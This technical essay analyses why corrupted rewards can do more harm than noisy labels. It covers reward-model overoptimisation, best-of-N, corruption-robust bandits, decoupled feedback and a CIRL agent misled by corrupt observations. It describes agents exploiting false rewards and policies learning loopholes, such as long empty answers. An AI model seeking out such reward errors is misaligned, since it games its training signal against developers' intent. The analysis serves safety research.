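Early experiments suggested that deep networks could cope with huge amounts of label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled digits to the training set for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10 by chance, but a network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. They explain that the effects of the random labels on the network largely cancel out, which leaves a small push towards the correct label.

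The result held only if the correct label remained the most common one and the network had more clean data as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, showed that the location of the errors matters as much as their number. A network still reached almost 100% accuracy when they changed 20% of the digit labels at random, but only about 80% when they changed the same number of labels in concentrated groups of similar images. They found that a network tends to predict the most common label among similar training examples, and errors rarely change which label is most common unless they are concentrated.

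Later work confirmed the tolerance in theory but found it less reliable in practice. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that certain deep networks, given unlimited data, reach the best possible accuracy for any symmetric error rate below $(K-1)/K$. With limited data, networks can memorise wrong labels. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises the evidence that they learn the simple patterns in the clean examples first and fit the wrong labels later. An agent that receives a freshly drawn reward at each visit is less prone to this problem because it doesn't train repeatedly on the same fixed errors.

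Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, found a simple way to limit memorisation. They took image features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on them, with no correction for noise. On photographs of 100 kinds of object with real human labelling errors, this method scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best of four specialised methods. On the noisiest labels for a ten-class dataset, it scored 95.7%, slightly below the best specialised method's 96.3%. By contrast, a standard image network trained from start to finish on noisy labels became less accurate as the noise increased.

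Where the errors fall can also cause problems for methods designed to handle noisy labels. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded inputs, for example by blurring images, and had a group of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on some of these datasets in ways they did not when a similar share of errors came from fallible raters.

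### Errors that depend on the state

*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) illustrates two kinds of label noise. Annotators may mistake wolves for huskies at about the same rate in every picture, but they mislabel blurry X-rays more often than clear ones. Noise that varies between inputs is harder to handle, and Im and Grigas proved that it can cause an unavoidable error proportional to the noise level.

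Zhu and colleagues bound the harm from such noise when it changes the most likely label for a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs and leaves a clear signal for the rest. With enough data, a learner that ignores the noise has an error rate at most $\varepsilon$ above the best possible. Without further assumptions, no learner can guarantee an excess below $(1 - 1/K)\,\varepsilon$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The share $\varepsilon$ can be much smaller than the share of wrong labels. In the noisiest version of the ten-class dataset, 40% of labels are wrong, but Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of images.

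Rewards can also mislead an agent when error rates vary between states, even if $a + b$ is below 1 in every state. Suppose a robot succeeds half the time in the kitchen, where the sensor misses 20% of successes and has no false positives. The average observed reward there is 0.4. In the bathroom the robot succeeds only 20% of the time, and the sensor detects every success but also reports success for 40% of failures. The average observed reward is then $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.52$, so the bathroom looks better. More readings will only make the robot more certain of the wrong ranking, and if it stays in the bathroom, it receives on average 0.3 less true reward per step than it would in the kitchen.

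Someone who knew the error rates for each room could still correct the rewards, since $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and $(0.52-0.4)/0.6 = 0.2$. *CleanRM* (2026) uses this kind of correction to train reward models, with error rates that vary between inputs. But the rates are hard to find, because majority voting can't detect an error that recurs at every visit. If the sensor in the shower always shows 1, all the readings agree, and the estimated matrix treats them as correct. Wang and colleagues avoid the No Free Lunch theorem by assuming that errors are random and occur at the same rates in every state.

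## Why can a few wrong rewards do more harm than a few wrong labels?

A wrong reward can lead an agent to the state where it occurs, and the agent may then collect it at every step, whereas a wrong label does harm only when its input comes up.

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 equally likely inputs and copies its training labels exactly. One wrong label then lowers its accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

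Suppose an agent can move freely among 1,000 states and stay in any of them. In 999 states, the true reward is 0.9 and the sensor shows 0.9. In the last state, the true reward is 0 but the sensor shows 1. An agent that maximises observed reward goes to this state and stays there, so it gets a true reward of 0 per step instead of the 0.9 it would get in any other state. The agents in Theorem 16 fail for the same reason, in environments where every state has some true reward. An agent that spread its time evenly over the states would lose only 0.1% of the best possible reward, the same share as the classifier.

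However, many wrong rewards are harmless. The table shows how much true reward the agent loses from a single wrong reading if the true and observed rewards are still both 0.9 in the other 999 states.

| The wrong reading | True reward | Observed reward | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worthless state looks best | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A worthless state looks fairly good | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A typical state looks worthless | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
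| The one outstanding state looks worthless | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

A single reward reading that is too high can make the agent lose all the true reward it could have earned, while hundreds that are too low may do no harm. Each wrong label lowers the copying classifier's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, whichever example it falls on.

### Where the errors are and where the policy goes

The same reasoning gives a bound for any environment. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward per step of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average observed reward. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest observed reward and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true reward. Adding and subtracting the observed rewards gives

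$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] - \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big].$$

The last bracket can't be negative, because no policy has a higher observed reward than $\hat\pi$. If we drop it and write the averages as sums over states, the regret per step is at most

$$\sum_s d_{\hat\pi}(s)\,\big[\hat R(s) - \dot R(s)\big] \;+\; \sum_s d_{\pi^*}(s)\,\big[\dot R(s) - \hat R(s)\big].$$

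The first sum is the overestimate in the states the chosen policy visits, and the second is the underestimate in the states the best policy visits. Errors in other states don't matter. In the example with 1,000 states, the overestimate is 1 and the underestimate is 0, so the bound is 1. The actual regret is 0.9, because the bound doesn't subtract the 0.1 by which the false reading exceeds the others.

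*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) derives a similar decomposition for agents that learn from a fixed dataset, and explains why overestimates are the greater danger. The agent uses estimates from the data to choose its policy, so it favours options whose estimates happen to be too high. The best policy doesn't depend on the data, so it isn't biased towards these errors.

This can happen even if the errors average out to zero for every option. Suppose one option is worth 1 per round and the data contain 10,000 tries of it, so its estimate is almost exact. Another 999 options are worth 0, and the data contain one try of each, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of these 999 estimates will be about 3.2, so a learner that picks the option with the highest average will choose one that is worth 0. More tries of each option would correct this kind of error,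 but not a systematic one.

For a classifier, the same steps lead to a much smaller bound. Let $\hat h$ be the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the observed labels $\tilde y$, and $h^*$ the one with the lowest loss on the true labels $y$. The excess loss of $\hat h$ is at most

$$\sum_x D(x)\big[L(y, \hat h(x)) - L(\tilde y, \hat h(x))\big] + \sum_x D(x)\big[L(\tilde y, h^*(x)) - L(y, h^*(x))\big].$$

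Both sums now have the same weights, $D(x)$, which don't depend on the classifier. Under the 0/1 loss, each bracket is zero if the label is right and at most 1 if it is wrong. If a share $\eta$ of inputs have wrong labels, the excess error is therefore at most $2\eta$, or 0.2% when one label in 1,000 is wrong.

A learner can lose the full 0.2% if it has to choose between two rules that differ on two inputs, where one rule is right on both and the other is wrong on both. If one of the two labels is wrong, each rule disagrees with one label, so the learner may pick the worse rule.

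This protection requires that the learner face the same inputs in use as in training. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, point out that a learner can ignore examples it is very unlikely to see in training, because they contribute very little to its error. The protection weakens when predictions affect later inputs, as with the imitation learner that drives off the road. In reinforcement learning there may be no such protection, as with the phone user whose map overstates the signal at one bad spot.

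### Fixed inputs, chosen answers

Many systems lie between these cases. A chatbot's users decide what to ask, but the chatbot decides how to answer. If prompts $x$ come from a fixed distribution $D(x)$ and the policy gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, each pair of prompt and answer has the weight

$$D(x)\,\pi(y \mid x).$$

The policy can put all of a prompt's weight on one answer, but it can't raise the prompt's total weight above $D(x)$. The harm therefore depends on how the errors are spread over prompts and answers.

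Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts, each with 1,000 possible answers, which makes a million prompt-answer pairs. In both rows of the table, 1,000 of these pairs have a false reward.

| Location of the false rewards | Share of pairs with a false reward | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer to one prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% of the reward |
| One answer to every prompt | 0.1% | All of the reward |

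In the first row, the chatbot can fail completely on one prompt, but the other 999 are unaffected. In the second row, every prompt has one worthless answer with the highest observed reward, so a chatbot that maximises observed reward always gives that answer.

An annotator would have to mislabel every prompt to produce the second pattern, because each wrong label creates false rewards only for its own input.

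A reward model can produce the second pattern from a much smaller mistake, because it applies what it has learned to all prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that learns to predict people's preferences from the length of an answer. This works well on the data if longer answers there usually contain more information, but the model may then overrate long, empty answers to every prompt. The book also warns that training against a reward model may lead a policy to styles, formats and loopholes that were rare in the data.

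A reward error on one prompt can affect other prompts unless the policy treats each prompt separately. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a behavior that earned false rewards on one prompt may spread to similar ones.

### Accurate reward models can still mislead

Developers usually test a reward model on answers like those in its training data. The model can have a low average error on this test and still make large errors on rare answers, and optimisation can make those answers common.

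Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the effect. Let $L$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the training distribution. For a policy $\pi$, the average observed reward and the average true reward differ by at most

$$\mathcal{C}(\pi)\sqrt{L}, \qquad \text{where } \mathcal{C}(\pi)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\text{probability under } \pi}{\text{probability in training}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

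The coverage factor $\mathcal{C}(\pi)$ is 1 if the policy produces the same distribution as the training data and grows as the policy concentrates on what was rare in that data. By the decomposition above, the regret is at most $[\mathcal{C}(\hat\pi) + \mathcal{C}(\pi^*)]\sqrt{L}$.

If the training data cover the 1,000 states equally, one error of size 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.001, whose square root is about 0.032. A policy that stays in one state has a coverage factor of $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. Multiplying the two gives 1, which is exactly how much the agent overrates the corrupt state, so the bound can't be improved in this case.

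A low error guarantees low regret under either of two conditions. The first is that both policies stay close to the training data. If neither policy is more than twice as likely as the training distribution to produce any given answer, both coverage factors are at most $\sqrt{2}$, and the regret in this example is at most 0.09.

A small average error also guarantees low regret if it is tiny compared with the probability of the rarest state. Suppose every state makes up at least a share $m$ of the training data, and the reward model's mean absolute error is $\varepsilon$. An error of size $e$ in one state adds at least $me$ to the mean, so the errors over all states add up to at most $\varepsilon/m$, and the regret can't exceed that sum. With 1,000 equally common states, a mean error of 0.0001 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. A single error of size 1 gives a mean error of 0.001, ten times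 too large for this guarantee.

Language models cannot meet the second condition in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. The rarest answer is therefore so improbable that no achievable error is low enough to compensate. Any protection has to come from the first condition or from some regularity in the errors.

Tang and colleagues also split the coverage factor into a part for prompts and a part for answers. If users ask the same kinds of questions as in the training data, the prompt part is 1, but the answer part can still be huge. But they calculate the answer part from the worst prompt, so one unusual prompt can make the bound large even when it hardly affects the average reward.

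Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a cleverer way of choosing answers can't remove the problem. They measure a comparison policy's coverage by how much more likely it is to give its answers than the original language model. For a policy that always gives one answer, this is 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer. For any selection method and any achievable coverage $C^*$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method's regret is at least

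$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C^*\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers. If the square root of that error is 0.01 and the good answer appears once in 2,500 tries, the regret can be at least 0.125, more than twelve times the typical error.

Huang and colleagues also studied best-of-N, a common method that generates $N$ answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with $N$ and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. This can happen if, for example, one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. The $N$ answers then include at least one such answer about 1% of the time when $N = 10$, 63% when $N = 1{,}000$, and over 99% when $N = 5{,}000$.

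Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on how one measures the reward model's error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) objects to squared error because it changes when all the scores are multiplied by a positive constant, even though best-of-N still picks the same answer. Best-of-N is optimal if one instead measures how often the reward model ranks a pair of answers wrongly and judges the method by its win rate.

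I find this a fair criticism of squared error, but pairwise accuracy can hide rare errors too.

 

In the example with one overrated answer in 1,000, only about one random pair in 500 contains that answer, so the reward model ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly. A policy that always gives the overrated answer still loses every comparison with a better answer.

The bounds are also hard to apply to reward models trained on human labels. They use the error relative to the true reward, which preference labels don't usually reveal, as Tang and colleagues note. Developers can measure only how well the model predicts the raters' judgements. If the raters favour long answers too much, a model that copies them perfectly will have no measured error but will still overrate long answers to every prompt.

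*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the policy's drift away from the training data. The method retrains the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But reweighting only changes how much each labelled answer counts, so it can't correct errors on kinds of answers that are missing from the data.

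### Adversaries with limited means

The comparison changes if we count errors by how much feedback they affect instead of how many states or answers. Researchers have studied this case for both labels and rewards by limiting how much an adversary can corrupt the feedback.

For labels, Kearns and Li's proof means that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\eta/(1-\eta)$ if an adversary can replace a share $\eta$ of the training examples. They also show that, given a finite set of rules and enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves any error rate above $4\eta$. If the adversary replaces 1% of the examples, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee is therefore between about 1% and 4%.

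Adversarial label noise does more harm than random noise, which more data can overcome, but the harm is still in proportion to the share of wrong labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the rate of adversarial noise is essentially a lower limit on the error.

The harm from wrong labels is no longer proportional to their number when the training data leave out part of what the learner will face. Kearns and Li show this for learners that see only positive examples. Suppose a form has 101 boxes, and an application is valid if one required box is ticked. The learner sees only valid applications and doesn't know which box is required. For each of the other 100 boxes, one valid application in 10,000 leaves only that box blank. An adversary who controls about one example in 10,000 can make the required box blank equally often, so the learner can't tell it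 from the others.

The learner now can't tell which box is required. If it picks the wrong one, it may accept every invalid application. If it requires all 101 boxes, it rejects 1% of the valid ones. So one bad example in 10,000 is enough to rule out a guarantee of less than 1% error. If the learner saw both valid and invalid applications, an adversary would need about one bad example in 100.

Lykouris and colleagues show how a small number of corrupted rewards can ruin a standard bandit algorithm. The algorithm tries each option in turn and permanently drops an option once its average reward falls below another's by a safety margin. Suppose two options give average rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and the algorithm runs for a million rounds. With a typical margin, an adversary can get the better option dropped by making it return zero reward in its first 220 or so tries. The algorithm then loses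 0.4 in nearly every remaining round, or almost 400,000 in total.

Lykouris and colleagues' remedy is to run several copies of the algorithm at different speeds and pick one at random each round to act and learn. If a slow copy is picked with probability $1/C$, it receives only about one unit of a total corruption of $C$. Slow copies can also drop options from the faster ones, which corrects early mistakes. Regret then grows in proportion to $C$, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this if it also keeps the very low regret possible without corruption.

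*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) extended the idea to MDPs. According to *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that work counts corrupted episodes, and its worst-case regret over $T$ episodes is of order $C\sqrt{T} + C^2$. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

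$$\sqrt{T} + C$$

for MDPs with a limited number of states and actions, even if the adversary also corrupts the transitions. Their method doesn't need to know $C$. It runs several algorithms side by side, each designed for a different amount of corruption, and learns which of them to rely on.

With a million episodes, each worth at most 1, and $C = 1{,}000$, the older formula gives 2 million, more than the 1 million an agent could lose. The newer one gives 2,000, or 0.2% of the possible reward. Both figures leave out constants, logarithms and the size of the MDP. Measured this way, a few wrong rewards do little more harm than a few wrong labels.

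Bandit feedback still lets each corrupted reward do more harm. Suppose one of ten options is worth 1 per round and the others nothing, and an adversary may cancel 100 rewards. The adversary changes the reward to 0 only when the learner tries the good option, so the learner sees only zeros until it has tried that option more than 100 times. Since it doesn't know which option is good, it may first have to try each of the other nine about 100 times, losing about 900 in reward. With full-information feedback, the learner would see every option's reward, so the adversary would have to hide the good option in every round and would run out of cancellations after 100 rounds.

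Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, obtain the matching result for linear bandits, in which each option has $d$ numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The adversary sees the learner's choice before altering the reward, and may also change the true weights from round to round. With $K$ options, the regret is of order $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can avoid the $dC$ term.

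The main obstacle was that many bandit algorithms scale up the rewards of rarely tried options. An algorithm that tries an option in only 1% of rounds multiplies each reward it observes for that option by 100 to make up for the rounds it missed. An adversary who waits for the rounds when the option is tried can shift the estimate by 100 for each unit of corruption. Di and Gu use a different estimate, which limits the influence of rarely tried options.

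### A permanently corrupt state exhausts any budget

These guarantees are useful because $C$ stays fixed while the data grow. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes this as dilution at a rate of $C/t$. For example, a total corruption of 90 can shift an average by 0.9 after 100 readings, but only by 0.009 after 10,000.

A permanently corrupt state prevents this dilution. In the house robot's shower, the true reward is 0.1 and the observed reward is 1, so every step there adds 0.9 to $C$. The table assumes the robot can choose any room at each step. It shows the guarantee $\sqrt{T} + C$, with constants omitted, for a robot that always chooses the shower while its sensor is faulty.

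| How long the sensor is faulty | $C$ | Guarantee per step, 10,000 steps | Guarantee per step, 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 steps | 90 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| First 1,000 steps | 900 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Always | $0.9\,T$ | 0.91 | 0.901 |

The robot can never lose more than 0.7 per step, the difference between the kitchen's 0.8 and the shower's 0.1. The guarantee in the last row is therefore true but uninformative, because it would hold even for a robot that always stayed in the shower.

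Some definitions of $C$ make this happen even if the robot avoids the shower. Wei and colleagues measure each episode's corruption at the worst state and action, whether or not the agent goes there. A state whose reward is wrong by the full range adds 1 to $C$ in every episode, so $C$ is at least $T$. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of measure with one that counts only the chosen action's corruption. Under the second measure, a robot that stays in the kitchen has $C = 0$. But the robot has no reason to stay there when the shower's reading is higher, so the measure doesn't help it choose.

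An adversary who corrupts a fixed share of all rewards also makes $C$ grow with time, but this can be much less harmful. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* gives an algorithm whose guarantee matches that of ordinary Q-learning, apart from an extra error that grows with the corrupted share. A robust average can discount false readings if they are only a small share of the readings in each state, but not in the shower, where all the readings are false.

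Permanent errors are also harmless if they are small enough relative to an action's shortfall, which is how much less it earns than the best action. Liu and colleagues study models that misjudge each action by at most $\rho$ times its shortfall. The same condition helps with false readings, because the best action then has no error and, if $\rho$ is below 1, no worse action's error is large enough to lift it above the best one. The shower falls short of the kitchen by 0.7, but its reading is wrong by 0.9, so $\rho$ would have to be about 1.3, which is above that limit. For linear bandits, where an error about one action affects the estimates for others, Liu and colleagues show that $\rho$ must be no larger than about $1/\sqrt{d}$.

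Corruption budgets for human feedback have the same limitation. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary sees each correct label and may flip at most $C$ of them, and the learner can't ask for a second label on the same attempt. A fixed $C$ suits a saboteur who flips 50 labels and then stops. But if raters wrongly prefer the longer answer in 5% of comparisons, the number of wrong labels grows with the data, from 50 in the first 1,000 to 50,000 in the first million.

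## Can feedback from several places recover the true reward?

A second source of feedback can expose a false reward if it doesn't share the fault. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no second source, because an agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot's sensor shows 1 in the shower, and nothing the robot observes in the kitchen can contradict that reading. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. They prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from enough other states, or from a single state that the designers have made safe.

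### Observation graphs

Everitt and colleagues extend the CRMDP so that the agent can learn about one state's reward while in another state. They call this decoupled feedback. In each state $s$, the agent sees a pair $(s', \hat{R}_s(s'))$, where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state and $\hat{R}_s(s')$ is a reading of its reward. The reading is blank if the agent can't observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$.

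"Corrupt" now describes the state where the agent takes a reading, not the state the reading is about. This definition fits sensor faults. If the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor, any reading the robot takes there may be false, even one about the kitchen. But a reading about the shower is correct if the robot takes it in the kitchen.

An observation graph has an arrow from $s$ to $s'$ if the agent can observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every arrow goes from a state to itself. With decoupled feedback, several arrows can lead to the same state, so the agent can compare observations of its reward from different states.

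Full-information feedback is not enough for such a comparison. All the scores a label provides come from the same annotator, so comparing them with each other cannot show whether the annotator is wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar graph for a different purpose, to learn faster. An arrow from one state-action pair to another means that trying the first also shows the agent what would have happened with the second. The main term of the regret bound depends on the size of the largest set of pairs with no cycle of arrows among them. With 1,000 pairs, that size is 1,000 if no pair reveals anything about another, and 1 if every pair reveals all the others. The extra observations are genuine, so the agent doesn't need to check them against each other.

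### Two rooms, one of them possibly corrupt

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two states, which we can call rooms. Each has a true reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one room is corrupt. In each pair of numbers, the first is room 1's reward and the second is room 2's.

| Feedback | Readings in room 1 | Readings in room 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
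| Ordinary | (0, blank) | (blank, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), because that would make both readings false and it knows that at most one room is corrupt. Room 1 may be corrupt and really worth 1, or room 2 may be corrupt and really worth 0. With decoupled feedback, the agent can conclude that the true rewards are (0, 1), because any other answer would mean it had taken a false reading in both rooms.

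The agent is lucky here that the readings agree. Suppose it reads (0, 1) in room 1 but (1, 1) in room 2. One of the rooms must be corrupt, but the agent can't tell which, so the true reward of room 1 could be 0 or 1. A third room would let the agent work out which value is correct.

### How many observers are enough?

The general result, Theorem 19 in the paper, assumes an environment without traps and limited reward corruption, with at most $q$ corrupt states. For each state $s'$, let $\mathcal{S}^{\text{obs}}_{s'}$ be the set of states from which the agent can observe the reward of $s'$. Suppose that for every $s'$, this set either

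- contains a safe state, or
- contains more than $2q$ states.

Then some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

The first half of the proof shows that the readings determine the true reward. If the agent takes a reading in a safe state, it can trust that reading. Otherwise it has readings from at least $2q + 1$ states. At most $q$ of these readings are false, so at least $q + 1$ are true, and the true ones all agree. The majority must therefore be right, even if all the false readings agree too. With only $2q$ states, the vote could be tied, as it was in the two rooms.

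The second half shows that an agent moving at random will eventually collect all the readings. Let $D$ be the expected travel time between the two states furthest apart, using the fastest route.

1. By Markov's inequality, the best route to a given state takes no more than $2D$ steps at least half the time.
2. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, a random walk follows that route for $2D$ steps with probability $1/|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}$. Each stretch of $2D$ steps therefore reaches the state with probability at least $1/(2|\mathcal{A}|^{2D})$, so the expected wait is at most $4D|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}$ steps.
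3. Each visit gives a reading about one of the $|\mathcal{S}|$ states at random, so the agent needs $|\mathcal{S}|$ visits on average to get a particular reading.
4. There are $|\mathcal{S}|^2$ pairs of states, which gives a total of at most

$$4D\,|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}\,|\mathcal{S}|^3.$$

This bound is finite, which is enough for the theorem, but it can be enormous. In a house with five rooms, where the robot can go from any room to any other in one step, the bound is 12,500 steps, but a random walk would collect all 25 readings in about 95 steps on average. On a grid of 25 tiles, where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, the bound is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps. An agent that knew the map could visit each tile in turn and wait there for all 25 readings, which would take about 2,400 steps in total.

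The condition on the number of observers is also stricter than necessary. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can identify corrupt states along the way and ignore them. Suppose $q = 1$, and the agent reads one room's reward as 0.2 from three places and 1 from a fourth. The fourth place must be corrupt, so from then on a single reading from anywhere else is enough to learn a room's reward.

### From true rewards to low regret

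The CR agent maximises expected true reward. Theorem 20 shows that under the same conditions, its average regret per step goes to zero. It fails in Theorem 16, but here decoupled feedback gives it better data.

The proof compares the CR agent with a simpler one that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs. The simpler agent's regret after $t$ steps is at most

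$$B(t) = 4D|\mathcal{A}|^{2D}|\mathcal{S}|^3 + c\,D|\mathcal{S}|\sqrt{t\,|\mathcal{A}|\log t} + \sqrt{t},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The first term covers exploration, the second covers UCRL2 when it works as intended, and the third covers the small chance that it fails. Since $B(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, the average $B(t)/t$ goes to zero.

The CR agent has the lowest possible expected regret under its own prior $b$, so its expected regret can't exceed $B(t)$ either. An environment $\mu$ with prior probability $b(\mu)$ contributes $b(\mu)$ times its regret to that expectation, so the regret in $\mu$ is at most $B(t)/b(\mu)$. If the agent gave the true environment a prior probability of one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times $B(t)$, but the average regret per step still goes to zero.

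### Actions, stories and careful evaluations

Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to three other ways of teaching an agent what people value. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers that reward from the person's actions. An agent can also learn values from stories, such as news reports, novels and films. In one form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally carefully evaluates a situation.

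| Source of feedback | Where the agent can learn about a state | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption at all |
| A person's actions | In states a few steps away | Often not, because there are too few such states |
| Stories | Wherever the agent can hear stories | Plausibly, because there are many such places |
| Careful evaluations | In the laboratory, a safe state | Yes, if people there can evaluate every state |

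A person's actions mostly reveal how nearby states compare. If someone in the hall turns towards the kitchen rather than the bathroom, a robot watching them learns something about those two rooms but nothing about the attic. The robot can learn about the attic from a story, whichever room it is in. An agent could still find a place where it hears only flattering stories about itself, but stories from elsewhere could outweigh these.

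Combining sources makes the condition easier to meet. Everitt and colleagues point out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. The house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Decoupled approval, a training method that asks for feedback on an action other than the one taken, applies the same idea to agents that can tamper with their feedback.

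### Can a robot that watches people be misled?

Everitt and colleagues report that AI safety researchers, in informal discussions at conferences, have disagreed about whether CIRL agents are vulnerable to corrupt feedback. One side argues that such an agent is safe because it treats what it observes only as evidence of the true reward, and so has no incentive to corrupt that evidence. The other side argues that the agent is just as vulnerable as one that receives rewards, because it observes only actions that depend on the reward.

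Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a CIRL agent is misled. In terms of the house robot, the robot can go to the kitchen or the shower by itself, or it can wait and let a person direct it with a gesture. While the robot is in the shower, it always sees the gesture for "stay". When it waits there, it ends up in the kitchen half the time. Two explanations fit:

- The person prefers the kitchen and gestures "leave", which works half the time. The shower is corrupt, so the robot misreads the gesture.
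- The person prefers the shower and gestures "stay", which works half the time. The robot reads the gesture correctly.

Both explanations predict the same observations in the shower. The person's gestures in the kitchen don't affect whether the robot goes to the shower, so the robot can't use them to learn which room the person prefers. If the robot considers corruption less likely than correct perception, it chooses the second explanation and stays in the shower. If the first explanation is true, the robot then has the maximum regret.

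This refutes the first side's argument. The robot isn't trying to corrupt its evidence, but neither is the CR agent in Theorem 16. However, the second side goes too far in claiming that the two kinds of agent are equally vulnerable. One false reading can mislead an ordinary agent, while this example also needs uncertainty about how well gestures work. If the robot knew how reliable each gesture was, it could reject one of the explanations. Everitt and colleagues suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable, because misleading them takes a much more elaborate construction.

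### Several labels for the same picture

Asking several annotators to label each picture is the supervised learning counterpart of decoupled feedback. This is easier to arrange than in reinforcement learning, because the annotators don't depend on where the learner is. If each annotator is wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among three is wrong 21.6% of the time. The error rate falls to 16.3% with five annotators and 7.8% with eleven.

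A majority vote gives careless annotators as much weight as careful ones. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each person's error rates without knowing any of the true answers. They were interested in patient records, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient. The method starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each person is wrong. It then re-estimates the answers, giving reliable people more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Researchers later used it widely for labels from online crowd workers.

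A simplified case with two labels shows how disagreements can reveal error rates. Suppose annotator $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$ whatever the true label is, and let $c_i = 2p_i - 1$. If errors are independent, annotators $i$ and $j$ agree with probability

$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + c_i c_j}{2}.$$

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pictures, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products are then $c_1c_2 = 0.48$, $c_1c_3 = 0.32$ and $c_2c_3 = 0.24$. It follows that

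$$c_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64,$$

so $c_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. In the first case, the annotators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. In the second, they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. This is the mirror world of the No Free Lunch argument again, and we need an assumption to exclude it, such as that most annotators do better than chance.

The calculation also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose all three annotators label small fluffy dogs as cats and get every other picture right. If these dogs make up 10% of the pictures, each annotator is right 90% of the time. But they agree on every picture, so the calculation gives each an accuracy of 100%. Hiring more annotators with the same misconception would only make the wrong answer look more certain. The same problem arises when language models are trained on majority-voted answers.

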